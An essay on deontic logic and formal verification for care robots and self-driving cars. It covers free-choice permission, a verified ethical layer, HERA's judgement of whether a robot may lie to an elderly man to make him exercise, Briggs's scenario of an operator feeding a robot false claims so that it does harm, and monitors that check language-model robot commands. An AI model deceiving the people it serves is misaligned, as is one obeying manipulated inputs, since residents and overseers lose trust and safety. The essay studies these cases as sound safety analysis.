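Booth's *Independent Alternatives* discusses a harder version of Ross's puzzle. Alicia ought to mail a letter, and she may use the phone. It doesn't seem to follow that she ought to mail the letter or use the phone, even though both acts are allowed. In Action Type Deontic Logic, however, the corresponding inference with "must" is valid, because if every acceptable act is a mailing and some are also phone calls, then every acceptable act is a mailing or a phone call.

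Booth explains that the conclusion wrongly presents using the phone as an independent way for Alicia to meet her obligation. A care robot could mislead people in the same way. If a nurse must record each dose and may sit down while doing so, the logic implies that she must record the dose or sit down. A new nurse who hears this from the robot might sit down without recording the dose.

Another problem arises when "or" is combined with "and". Suppose the only acceptable acts are giving Mr Lind paracetamol and giving Mrs Holm ibuprofen. "Paracetamol or ibuprofen" covers both acts, because each drug has an acceptable use. "Give to Mr Lind, and give paracetamol or ibuprofen" covers the first act, so the logic permits it. A nurse who hears "The robot may give Mr Lind paracetamol or ibuprofen" would wrongly conclude that it may give him ibuprofen, and the special "or" does not prevent this mistake.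 Engineers could use separate basic types for "Mr Lind gets paracetamol" and "Mr Lind gets ibuprofen", but the logic does not require them to.

### What the idealisations would cost a robot

Bentzen lists several simplifying assumptions and presents the logic as a foundation for further work. Each assumption leaves out something that matters for a care robot.

- **One agent.** The logic cannot express "the robot or the night nurse must stay with Mrs Holm", or divide the work of lifting her between two robots. In the 2010 dissertation Bentzen also introduces action types into the logic of "sees to it that", which is made for several agents.
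- **One situation and no sequences.** Knocking and then entering is a different act from entering and then knocking, but the logic has no way to order the two. The designers also need a new set G whenever the situation changes.
- **No conflicts or exceptions.** Since G is never empty, must[T] and must[not T] cannot both be true. If the rules require the robot both to relieve pain and to withhold the drug, no model fits them, and everything follows.
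- **No violations.** The logic presupposes that the agent chooses an acceptable act. A robot that has already woken Mr Lind against the rules cannot use it to work out what it must do next, so contrary-to-duty obligations are out of reach.
- **No quantifiers.** As in SDL, "every resident" has to become a list of names.
- **A given set of acceptable acts.** The logic leaves open whether law, custom or morality makes an act acceptable, and somebody has to decide before the robot can reason about anything.

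Leaving unacceptable acts out of the model also means that a forbidden type covers nothing, so the model cannot distinguish striking a resident from humming during a concert if both are forbidden. Bentzen suggests adding unacceptable tokens or ranking the tokens by preference. Either change would let a designer represent violations, and a ranking could also show that one violation is worse than another.

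### Permission for every way of acting

A proof of may[lift Mrs Holm] shows only that there is some acceptable way to lift her. A robot that treats the proof as permitting every way of lifting her could grip her too hard. P in SDL has the same limitation, because it is true that the robot may lift her if it does so in at least one ideal world.

The notion of strong permission in Alan Ross Anderson's 1966 logic of prudence would exclude the bad grip. An act is strongly permitted when every possible world in which somebody does it is free of violations. If lifting Mrs Holm is strongly permitted, every way of lifting her is acceptable. Strong permission makes free choice valid, because if every case of A or B is acceptable, so is every case of A and every case of B. It also stops permission for A from implying permission for A or B, because some cases of B may be unacceptable.

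But this notion doesn't match what people mean by "may". Bentzen points out that it makes "you may eat" imply "you may eat and hit the waiter". It also blocks the step from "you may invite Beth and Smilla" to "you may invite Beth", which seems as safe as any inference about permission. Anderson's name for the logic helps explain why it blocks this step, since it can be prudent to jump from a plane and wear a parachute without it being prudent to jump from a plane.

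Ron van der Meyden's dynamic logic of permission (1996) has a similar notion. It represents acts as sequences of states, so it can distinguish knocking before entering from knocking afterwards. An act has free-choice permission only if every way of carrying it out is permitted. Bentzen reports Frank Veltman's objection that one way of eating a pear is to eat it while killing somebody, so in this logic nobody may eat a pear. The logic also defines obligation through a second, weaker kind of permission, and Ross's paradox returns for obligations.

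A robot can use both notions. When people grant permission, they usually mean that some normal way of acting is acceptable. Before a robot moves, it must check that every act fitting its plan is acceptable, and it can meet that stricter standard by describing its plan in enough detail. The robot would need both kinds of "may" and unacceptable tokens in its models, which Action Type Deontic Logic lacks. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) reports that most researchers accept both weak and strong permission, and that Wang and Wang axiomatised a logic of strong permission in 2023.

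### Changing "or" everywhere

Thomas Ede Zimmermann proposed in 2000 that "or" always introduces a list of possibilities, whether or not it appears within the scope of "may". This makes free choice valid, but Bentzen notes two problems. One is that "Mr X must take a taxi or a bus" then means that he must take a taxi or that he must take a bus, when he actually has a choice. Bart Geurts offered a repair in 2005.

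The other problem remains. If "or" always lists live possibilities, one can no longer infer "A or B" from A in factual matters. Suppose a robot's code requires it to call a nurse if a resident has fallen or wandered off, and the robot sees Mr Lind on the floor. It knows he hasn't wandered off, so it could not derive "he has fallen or wandered off" and might not call anyone.

### Free choice with a guard

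Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, think that free choice is too strong even when it doesn't permit everything. At a formal dinner you may eat or talk, but you may not talk while eating. If free choice always held, you would have permission to eat and permission to talk, so as soon as you began to eat, talking would be both permitted and forbidden.

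They distinguish two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted when nothing forbids it, and strongly permitted when some norm explicitly allows it. (This differs from Anderson's strong permission, which concerns every way of doing an act.) Writing P_w for weak permission and P_s for explicit permission, they restrict free choice with two axioms:

- (P_s(A ∨ B) ∧ O(¬A)) → P_s(B)
- (P_s(A ∨ B) ∧ P_w(A) ∧ P_w(B)) → (P_s(A) ∧ P_s(B))

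If a nurse allows paracetamol or ibuprofen and the code forbids ibuprofen for Mr Lind, the first axiom permits the robot to give him paracetamol. If the code forbids neither drug, the second axiom permits the robot to give him either one. Unlike unrestricted free choice, the axioms never permit something that is forbidden.

The second axiom requires a proof that neither drug is forbidden, so a gap in Mr Lind's record causes the same problem as the gap in Mrs Holm's. A cautious robot has to ask, and a robot that treats unrecorded prohibitions as absent may harm him. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* also restricts free choice, because the unrestricted principle implies that a customer is permitted not to pay a restaurant bill.

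Governatori and Rotolo build six systems around their guard. Four give up the rule that whatever follows from a permitted or obligatory act has the same status. In these four, "you may post the letter" no longer implies "you may post it or burn it", but they also lose double prohibition. The other two keep the rule, so they preserve double prohibition but wrongly allow Ross's step.

### Keeping both inferences

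A logic that keeps both free choice and double prohibition must give up part of ordinary reasoning. Goldstein gives up transitivity. On his homogeneity account, "you may do A or B" has no truth value when only one of the acts is allowed, and an inference need only preserve truth when its conclusion has a truth value. "You may post the letter" therefore implies "you may post it or burn it", because that conclusion has a truth value only if both acts are allowed or both are forbidden. "You may post it or burn it" in turn implies "you may burn it", but "you may post it" does not.

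This would be a problem for a robot that acts on proofs, because a program that checks a proof one line at a time would approve both steps and let the robot burn the letter. Human overseers, whom Bringsjord and colleagues want to be able to follow each line, would do the same.

Aloni (2022) proposed a logic that gives up contraposition instead in *Logic and conversation*, and Aloni, Anttila and Yang (2023) gave it a complete set of proof rules in *State-based Modal Logics for Free Choice*. The logic evaluates sentences against sets of possible worlds. A set supports "A or B" if one can divide it into a part that supports A and a part that supports B, and normally either part may be empty. Aloni hypothesizes that people tend to overlook empty cases when they interpret a sentence. The logic models this tendency by adding the condition "and this part is not empty" throughout the sentence. "You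 may have sole or lobster" then requires some permitted worlds with sole and some with lobster, which gives free choice.

Double prohibition survives because the logic has separate conditions for rejecting a sentence:

1. A set rejects "A or B" only if it rejects both.
2. A set rejects "A, and not empty" if one can divide it into a part that rejects A and a part that rejects "not empty".
3. Only the empty set rejects "not empty", so the part that rejects A must be the whole set.

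The added condition therefore has no effect under negation, and "you may not have sole or lobster" excludes both dishes. If sole is allowed and lobster isn't, the logic supports neither "you may have sole or lobster" nor its negation.

The logic is inconvenient for theorem provers mainly because two formulas can be equivalent while their negations are not. Replacing a formula inside a negation with an equivalent one may therefore change the meaning, so a program must first check that the negations are equivalent too. In continuing work on the logic, *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* (2026) translates a variant of it into another modal logic.

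The table compares these systems on five inferences about permission. Its entries for Aloni's logic are based on the assumption that the "not empty" condition applies to both premises and conclusions. In its entries for Anderson's logic, "may not" means that strong permission is absent.

| Logic | "May A or B" implies "may A" | "May A" implies "may A or B" | "May not A or B" implies "may not A" | "May A and B" implies "may A" | "May A" implies "may A and B" |
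|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary judgement* | *yes* | *no* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* |
| SDL | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Action Type Deontic Logic | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Anderson's strong permission | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Governatori and Rotolo, four weaker systems | if A is not forbidden | no | no | no | no |
| Governatori and Rotolo, two stronger systems | if A is not forbidden | yes | yes | yes | no |
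| Goldstein | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Aloni and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

### Tests that no logic can pass together

Aloni's logic matches ordinary judgement on all five inferences but fails some other tests. It accepts Booth's bad inference about the letter and the phone, because it requires only that some acceptable case involves the phone. It also fails one of Bentzen's benchmarks, that "you may run or you may not run" is always true, where "may not run" means you are free not to run. If you must run, no permitted case has you not running, so the "not empty" condition makes the sentence fail.

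That benchmark conflicts with another inference most people accept, from "you may do A or you may do B" to "you may do A and you may do B". If a logic with ordinary chaining had both, "you may run or you may not run" would always be true, so "you may run and you may not run" would be too, and nobody would ever have a duty to run or to do anything else. Bentzen's logic keeps the benchmark, but he admits that it lacks the inference, which he expects many people to accept. Aloni's logic can deliver the inference under certain conditions, but without the benchmark.

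Booth's account conflicts with a different benchmark. Suppose a robot may open the medicine cabinet and write in the log, but may not do either alone. By Bentzen's benchmark, it follows that the robot may open the cabinet or write in the log. For Booth, this does not follow, because the sentence suggests that each act is acceptable without the other. A nurse who heard it might well agree with Booth and expect the robot to open the cabinet without leaving a record.

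No logic can therefore satisfy all these judgements at once, so designers have to choose which errors to accept. If the robot fails to infer that it may open the cabinet, it only has to ask the nurse, but if it wrongly infers that it may do so without a log entry, a missing dose could go unnoticed.

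## What has been proved about actual robots

Researchers have proved several properties of working robots and driving software. Each proof is about a mathematical model of part of a machine and holds under assumptions that engineers have to check in some other way.

### A robot with a verified ethical layer

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues from Bristol and Liverpool built what they believe to be the first formally verified ethical robot. The team included Alan Winfield, whose earlier robot had wavered over which of two human stand-ins to save from a hole. The new experiment used two small humanoid NAO robots, one as the ethical robot and the other in the role of a human.

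A typical controller sets a goal, breaks it into tasks and turns the tasks into movements. The team inserted an ethical layer between the tasks and the movements:

1. The controller proposes tasks, which in the experiments were places to walk to.
2. A simulator predicts, for each task, how close the robot and the human would come to danger.
3. If every proposed task would let the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three more. Each is a point where the robot could step into the human's path.
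4. A decision module compares all the tasks and passes on the best one.

A recorder, which the team calls an ethical black box, logs the data and the reasons for each choice. The third step lets the robot detect a duty to act, which it would have no occasion to do if it only checked its own plans.

The team used Isaac Asimov's three laws as the ethical code for its tests, without recommending them. In order of priority, the robot must keep the human from harm, obey orders and protect itself. The decision module compares tasks by one law at a time and moves to the next law only if they tie. Each law has a threshold for what counts as a tie. In most of the experiments, two tasks counted as equally safe for the human if both left the human at least 1.5 metres from danger.

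The robots moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena containing two objects, one of which the researchers had designated dangerous. The ethical robot went to the safe object when its own goal was the dangerous one, but it obeyed when the human ordered it to the dangerous one. When the human headed for the dangerous object, the robot stepped in and the human stopped, even if the robot had an order to carry out first. The paper describes only one trial of each kind, chosen as representative of several, so it shows that the layer can work but not how often it would fail.

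For the proof, the team used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach and tests whether a property holds in all of them. They translated the decision module's code into a model and had the checker supply every possible result of comparing the tasks. For two tasks, the checker confirmed three properties:

- The robot chooses a task only if the other one is no safer for the human.
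- If the chosen task is worse for obeying an order, the other one is more dangerous for the human.
- If the chosen task is more dangerous for the robot, the other one is worse for the human or for obedience.

Each check took less than a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week. They then assumed that if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3, task 1 is safer than task 3. This reduced the number of cases, and each check finished in 64 to 76 hours. Without the assumption, the checker also found cases in which the robot chose nothing, because the comparisons formed a cycle and no task was best.

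The three properties nearly restate the rule that the decision module applies. A chosen task must beat every other task, so no other task can be better under the first law, which is easy to prove by hand for any number of tasks. The model check mainly adds evidence that the program follows the rule, but the checker examined a model of the code, not the Python program itself. The check covered at most three tasks, which the team considered enough because the planner adds three, but the robot chose among five in the rescue trials.

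The proof does not cover the simulator, which assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. A confused resident might not fit any of these assumptions. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and aim instead to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". An earlier attempt to verify Winfield's previous robot, using a grid of 25 squares, produced probabilities very different from those in the experiments.

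The proof also doesn't determine what the thresholds should be. In one trial the researchers reduced the danger distance to 1 metre and added a preference for reaching the meeting point early. The robot then stopped the human much closer to the dangerous object. The verified properties hold for either distance, so somebody has to decide which distance to use.

### What a self-driving car ought to do

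Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, used a deontic logic called Dominance Act Utilitarianism to analyse Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division that would supposedly prevent all accidents if every car followed them. The rules are in plain English, for example "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". The logic combines Horty's account of what agents ought to see to with operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually".

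Even the first of these can be translated in more than one way. If it means the car ought to see to it that it doesn't hit the car ahead, the duty disappears once a crash is unavoidable, because no option then guarantees that there is no crash. If it means the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing a crash, the duty remains, and a car that cannot avoid the crash fulfils it trivially.

The right-of-way rule is harder to translate. The first translation required each car to see to it that it doesn't proceed or that every other car gives way. If a car skids on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, only the second option is left, so the car ought to make every other car give way, which is unreasonable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore changed the rule to "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed". But this is logically equivalent to "the car does not proceed,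 or it has been granted right of way", so by the same derivation, it seems that a skidding car ought to see to it that it is granted right of way.

Their main criticism concerns accidents between other cars. Under Mobileye's proposal, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and another car. Yet a driver who keeps braking can make the car behind brake too, so that a third car runs into it. Let φ be an accident between two other cars that our car could help to bring about, and let D(φ) mean that our car sees to it that φ happens although it could have done otherwise. Refraining from this is D(¬D(φ)). The argument then has three steps:

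1. The proposal allows the car to refrain from refraining, which is D(¬D(¬D(φ))).
2. In Horty's logic, D(¬D(¬D(φ))) is equivalent to D(φ).
3. So the proposal allows the car to help bring about the accident.

Only the second step is a theorem. The first is an interpretation, because a rule that doesn't make a car responsible for other people's accidents need not permit it to cause them deliberately. D(φ) also means that the car's choice guarantees the accident, whereas repeated braking only makes one more likely. And the analysis leaves out two of Mobileye's six rules as too vague to formalise. One of them, "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it", might forbid such braking. The derivation is still useful because it gives Mobileye a precise question to answer.

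Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that finds a controller's obligations. It represents the controller as a network of states and gives each transition a number for how desirable that transition is. For every action available now, the program calculates the values of the best and worst futures that could follow. It discards an action if the worst future of some other action is better than the best future of that action. If a statement P holds in every future of every remaining action, the controller ought to see to it that P.

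They tried this on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. The car had no obligation to avoid collisions forever, since a reckless driver could hit it whatever it did. They modified the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and the other driver was aggressive. When they placed a high value on yielding, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. With different values, it lost this obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively. In another variant, an ambulance lost its permission to leave the highway early when they placed a high value on polite cruising.

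So an "obligation" here is whatever scores best by the controller's own numbers, whether or not anybody would call it right. A car can have an obligation in this sense and still fail to meet it. The program helps engineers find out which obligations follow from their numbers before they put the car on the road.

### Proving that a robot doesn't run into people

Collisions are easier to define than wrongdoing, since two things collide when the distance between them is zero. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) modeled a wheeled robot by its control program and the differential equations of its motion. They then used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to show that no possible run of the model violates a safety condition about collisions. Testing could not show this, because the model has infinitely many possible runs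 and tests cover only finitely many.

Even collisions raise a question of blame, because somebody can walk into a robot that is standing still. The team therefore proved four versions of safety:

| Version | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive | It hits nothing while it is moving | They have a known top speed |
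| Passive friendly | While moving, it also leaves others enough room to stop | They have a known top speed, braking ability and reaction time |
| Passive orientation | It hits nothing while moving, except something it couldn't see while it stayed within the area it could see | They have a known top speed |

A passively safe robot may stop right in front of a resident who is walking too fast to avoid it. The friendly version prevents this by requiring a distance greater than V²/(2b) + τV, where V is the resident's top speed, b is the rate at which they can slow down and τ is their reaction time. For a resident who walks at up to 1 metre per second, needs half a second to react and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, the distance must be greater than 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre.

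In their proof, Mitsch and colleagues also corrected an older method of avoiding obstacles, which left out the time a robot takes to react. They worked out the extra distance that reaction time requires. To keep the mathematics decidable, they described the robot's curves with additional differential equations, because adding sines and cosines to real-number arithmetic would have made it undecidable.

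The guarantee holds only if the robot matches the physical model. Its brakes must have at least a known strength, its controller must react within a known time, and its sensors must have limited errors. If the wheels slip on spilled soup, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the robot.

### HERA and the lying robot

A collision is a collision however it comes about, whereas moral judgements often depend on how somebody achieves a result. Bentzen and two computer scientists developed HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", for judgements of this kind. As Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, explain, the software doesn't search for a proof from axioms. People first describe the situation in a causal model, which lists:

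- the actions open to the robot;
- their possible consequences, and what brings each one about;
- a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is;
- what the robot intends by each action.

HERA represents each ethical principle as a formula and calculates whether the formula is true of an action in the model. The principles include utilitarianism, double effect, and a Pareto principle that permits an option unless another is better in some respect and worse in none. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a principle about treating people as means. If the principles conflict, the robot can pause and ask a person.

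In one of the team's examples, a robot has the task of getting Mr Smith, who is elderly and unmotivated, to exercise. It could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. The model is a chain:

lie → false belief (−1) → motivation → exercise → health (+5)

If Mr Smith stays unhealthy, that counts as −5. Utilitarianism permits the lie, because −1 + 5 = 4 is better than −5. Double effect has five conditions:

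1. *The act itself is good or neutral.* The model gives lying no value of its own, so it passes.
2. *The robot intends nothing bad.* It intends only Mr Smith's health, so it passes.
3. *The robot intends something good.* It passes for the same reason.
4. *Nothing bad is a means to something good.* To test this, HERA keeps the lie in the model but switches off the false belief. Mr Smith then isn't motivated, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. His health depends on his being deceived, so the lie fails.
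5. *The good outweighs the bad.* The total is 4, so it passes.

The principle of double effect forbids the lie, because failing one of its conditions is enough to make an action impermissible. The Pareto principle permits both lying and not lying, since each is better than the other in one respect.

The verdict depends heavily on how people draw the model. If they draw the lie as causing the motivation directly, with the false belief as a separate result, switching off the false belief leaves Mr Smith healthy. All five conditions then hold, and double effect permits the lie. HERA calculates correctly in both cases.

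The test for causes also has a weakness. HERA's version of double effect permits the crew of a sinking boat to throw the heaviest passenger into the sea to save the other three. That passenger would drown anyway, so by this test throwing him overboard does not cause his death. Similarly, in a model that leaves out time, a robot that hastens a dying patient's death would not count as causing it.

HERA avoids the problem of unprovable duties because its model gives every variable a value and the calculation always finishes. But a fact missing from the model can lead to a wrong answer. If the causal model omits Mrs Holm's allergy, penicillin has no bad consequence in the model and HERA permits it, whereas a cautious robot that needed a proof would ask.

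Lindner and colleagues deal with part of this by giving the robot several models, each with a probability. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot doesn't know whether people value cakes or deaths. After it sees somebody praise a cake and somebody condemn a death, its confidence that utilitarianism permits baking a cake rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and its confidence that utilitarianism permits killing three people falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Since 20 per cent is still alarmingly high, designers would also have to decide how confident a robot must be before it acts. The method covers uncertainty about values, but Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes for future work.

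Somebody also has to write these models in detail. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar model for a smart home during a fire, which even includes the rule that turning on the lights causes them to be on. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that a HERA agent cannot revise its causal models when it meets a new situation. The HERA team's robot, IMMANUEL, uses HERA to judge dilemmas and explain its verdicts in conversation, which is much easier than deciding what to do on a ward.

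People must also choose a principle. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, Bentzen (2016) recommends the Pareto principle for most civilian robots, and less strict principles such as double effect for disasters and war. He admits that it is difficult to draw precise boundaries between these contexts.

### Correct reasoning from wrong inputs

The ethical layer from Bristol and Liverpool received the robots' positions from four tracking cameras, and the experimenters had specified which object was dangerous. A care robot would have to gather such information itself, often from people who are mistaken or lying.

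In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs shows how much can go wrong even with a trivial moral code. He imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of drink cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. The operator is malicious and wants the robot to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else.

1. The operator tells the robot to drive straight ahead while it is facing the red tower. The robot has no information connecting "go straight" with knocking things down, so it obeys.
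2. The designers add that information. The operator now claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The robot believes this and knocks the tower down.
3. The designers make the robot trust its sensors over what people tell it. The operator claims that the owner has given him the tower, and down it goes.
4. The designers make the robot disbelieve anyone who has given it an unethical order. This stops the operator, but it also stops an honest user who mixed up the towers and can't get the robot to accept her explanation.

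The robot applies its rule perfectly every time, but it can still cause harm if someone gives it false information. In a care home, a visitor might wrongly tell the robot that the doctor has approved ibuprofen for Mr Lind. The robot could then correctly deduce from this that it may give him the drug, which could damage his kidneys. Briggs suggests that the robot question people before it decides whether to trust them, for example by pointing out that going straight will knock over the red tower. This would catch honest mistakes, but a determined liar could keep lying.

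### When people ignore the robot

Many of a care robot's safety functions work only if somebody responds to them. For example, a robot may remind a resident that the oven is on, but she has to turn it off. Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, note that designers often intend this so that residents keep doing things for themselves. They argue that a robot's safety therefore depends on its "social credibility", meaning how well it follows the social norms of its surroundings.

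A robot that interrupts conversations or follows people into the bathroom loses credibility, and its users may switch it off or ignore its warnings. They may also try to fix the robot instead of the hazard, as pilots sometimes try to work out what the autopilot is doing when it behaves unexpectedly. The evidence comes mostly from other fields. In one study, drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it was helpful. Menon and Holthaus did not measure the effect in a care home, but it seems plausible there.

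If they are right, a robot that stops and asks whenever it lacks a proof could become less safe by asking too often. A nurse who has answered thirty needless questions may ignore the next one, about a missing allergy record. The lie to Mr Smith also looks worse, because if he finds out that nobody was going to scrap the robot, he may stop believing its reminders about his medicine. The causal model leaves out this consequence.

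### Robots controlled by language models

The verified robots had controllers that people had written and could analyse. By late 2026, general-purpose language models could also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in the company's related test with physical robot arms, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 79, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 75.

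Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second, ahead of every control system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. These figures measure only whether robots finish their tasks, and a robot could finish a task while breaking the household's rules.

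A language model doesn't derive its actions from a list of formulas, so a proof about such a list doesn't show what the model will do. Engineers can instead check each action the model outputs. The work of Mitsch and colleagues suits this well. They proved which control decisions are safe whatever algorithm makes them, and derived conditions that a monitor can check while the robot is running. If a language model outputs a command to drive too fast towards a resident, the monitor can make the robot brake.

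An ethical layer could check a language model's proposals in a similar way if they are simple enough to simulate. In tests before the autumn of 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. The model's commands to the controller would be a convenient thing to check, since "go to room 4" is much easier to compare with a rule than a stream of joint angles.

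The existing proofs don't automatically apply to robots with different bodies. The proof about wheeled robots relies on the robot being able to brake at any time, but a humanoid that stops mid-step may fall on the person it was stopping to avoid.

A language model can also introduce errors when it interprets the rules. In the test by Ozeki and colleagues, GPT-4o misjudged 3 per cent of the inferences about duties and permissions after seeing solved examples, and the small model Phi-3-mini misjudged 26 per cent. Both models are from 2024, and current ones are probably better. But if a model misunderstands a nurse's instruction, the robot will check its actions against the wrong rule.

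### Logic among other safeguards

Bentzen concludes that logic should play only a limited part in a social robot's safety architecture, alongside other principles of safe design. The Care-O-bot, an assistive robot that Menon and Holthaus describe, has several safeguards that involve no moral reasoning. Three laser scanners detect obstacles all around its base, and a dedicated safety controller can cut the power to its joints. People can also stop it with a button on its front or back, or with a wireless switch. These safeguards work even if the robot has proved from a false premise that it ought to keep going.

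The robot's sensors leave gaps. The scanners look out at ankle height, and the arm joint has no sensors to stop it from crushing somebody, so a person has to watch the robot whenever it uses its arms near people. The table pairs the main kinds of failure with safeguards that could cover them.

| Failure | Safeguard | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The robot plans something its rules forbid | A logical check of each plan | Bad rules, wrong facts and wrong predictions |
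| It drives too fast or too close | A monitor based on a proof about its motion | Slippery floors, weak brakes and walking robots |
| Its software fails near a person | Scanners, power cut-off and emergency stops | Situations in which stopping does harm |
| Its arm hits or squeezes somebody | Weak motors and soft surfaces | Heavy work such as lifting residents |
| A record or sensor is wrong | A second sensor, or a nurse who confirms the fact | Errors that both sources share |
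| It misses a duty to act | Call buttons and regular rounds by staff | Emergencies between rounds, if the resident can't reach the button |
| People ignore its warnings | Fewer and better-timed interruptions, and alarms that go straight to staff | Times when no staff are free |
| Harm happens anyway | A log of what the robot sensed and why it acted | The harm itself, since a log only helps to prevent the next case |

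Bremner and colleagues mention another safeguard, a monitor that detects when the world no longer fits the assumptions behind a proof. For their robot, the monitor could raise an alarm if a person stopped walking in a straight line. The robot would then at least have a signal that its next action was unverified.

Safeguards can also conflict. If the robot is lifting Mrs Holm and a scanner detects her slipper on the floor, cutting the power to its joints might make it drop her or leave her hanging in its arms. Engineers therefore have to define a safe stop for each task. For lifting, they may decide that the robot should lower her onto the bed before it stops.
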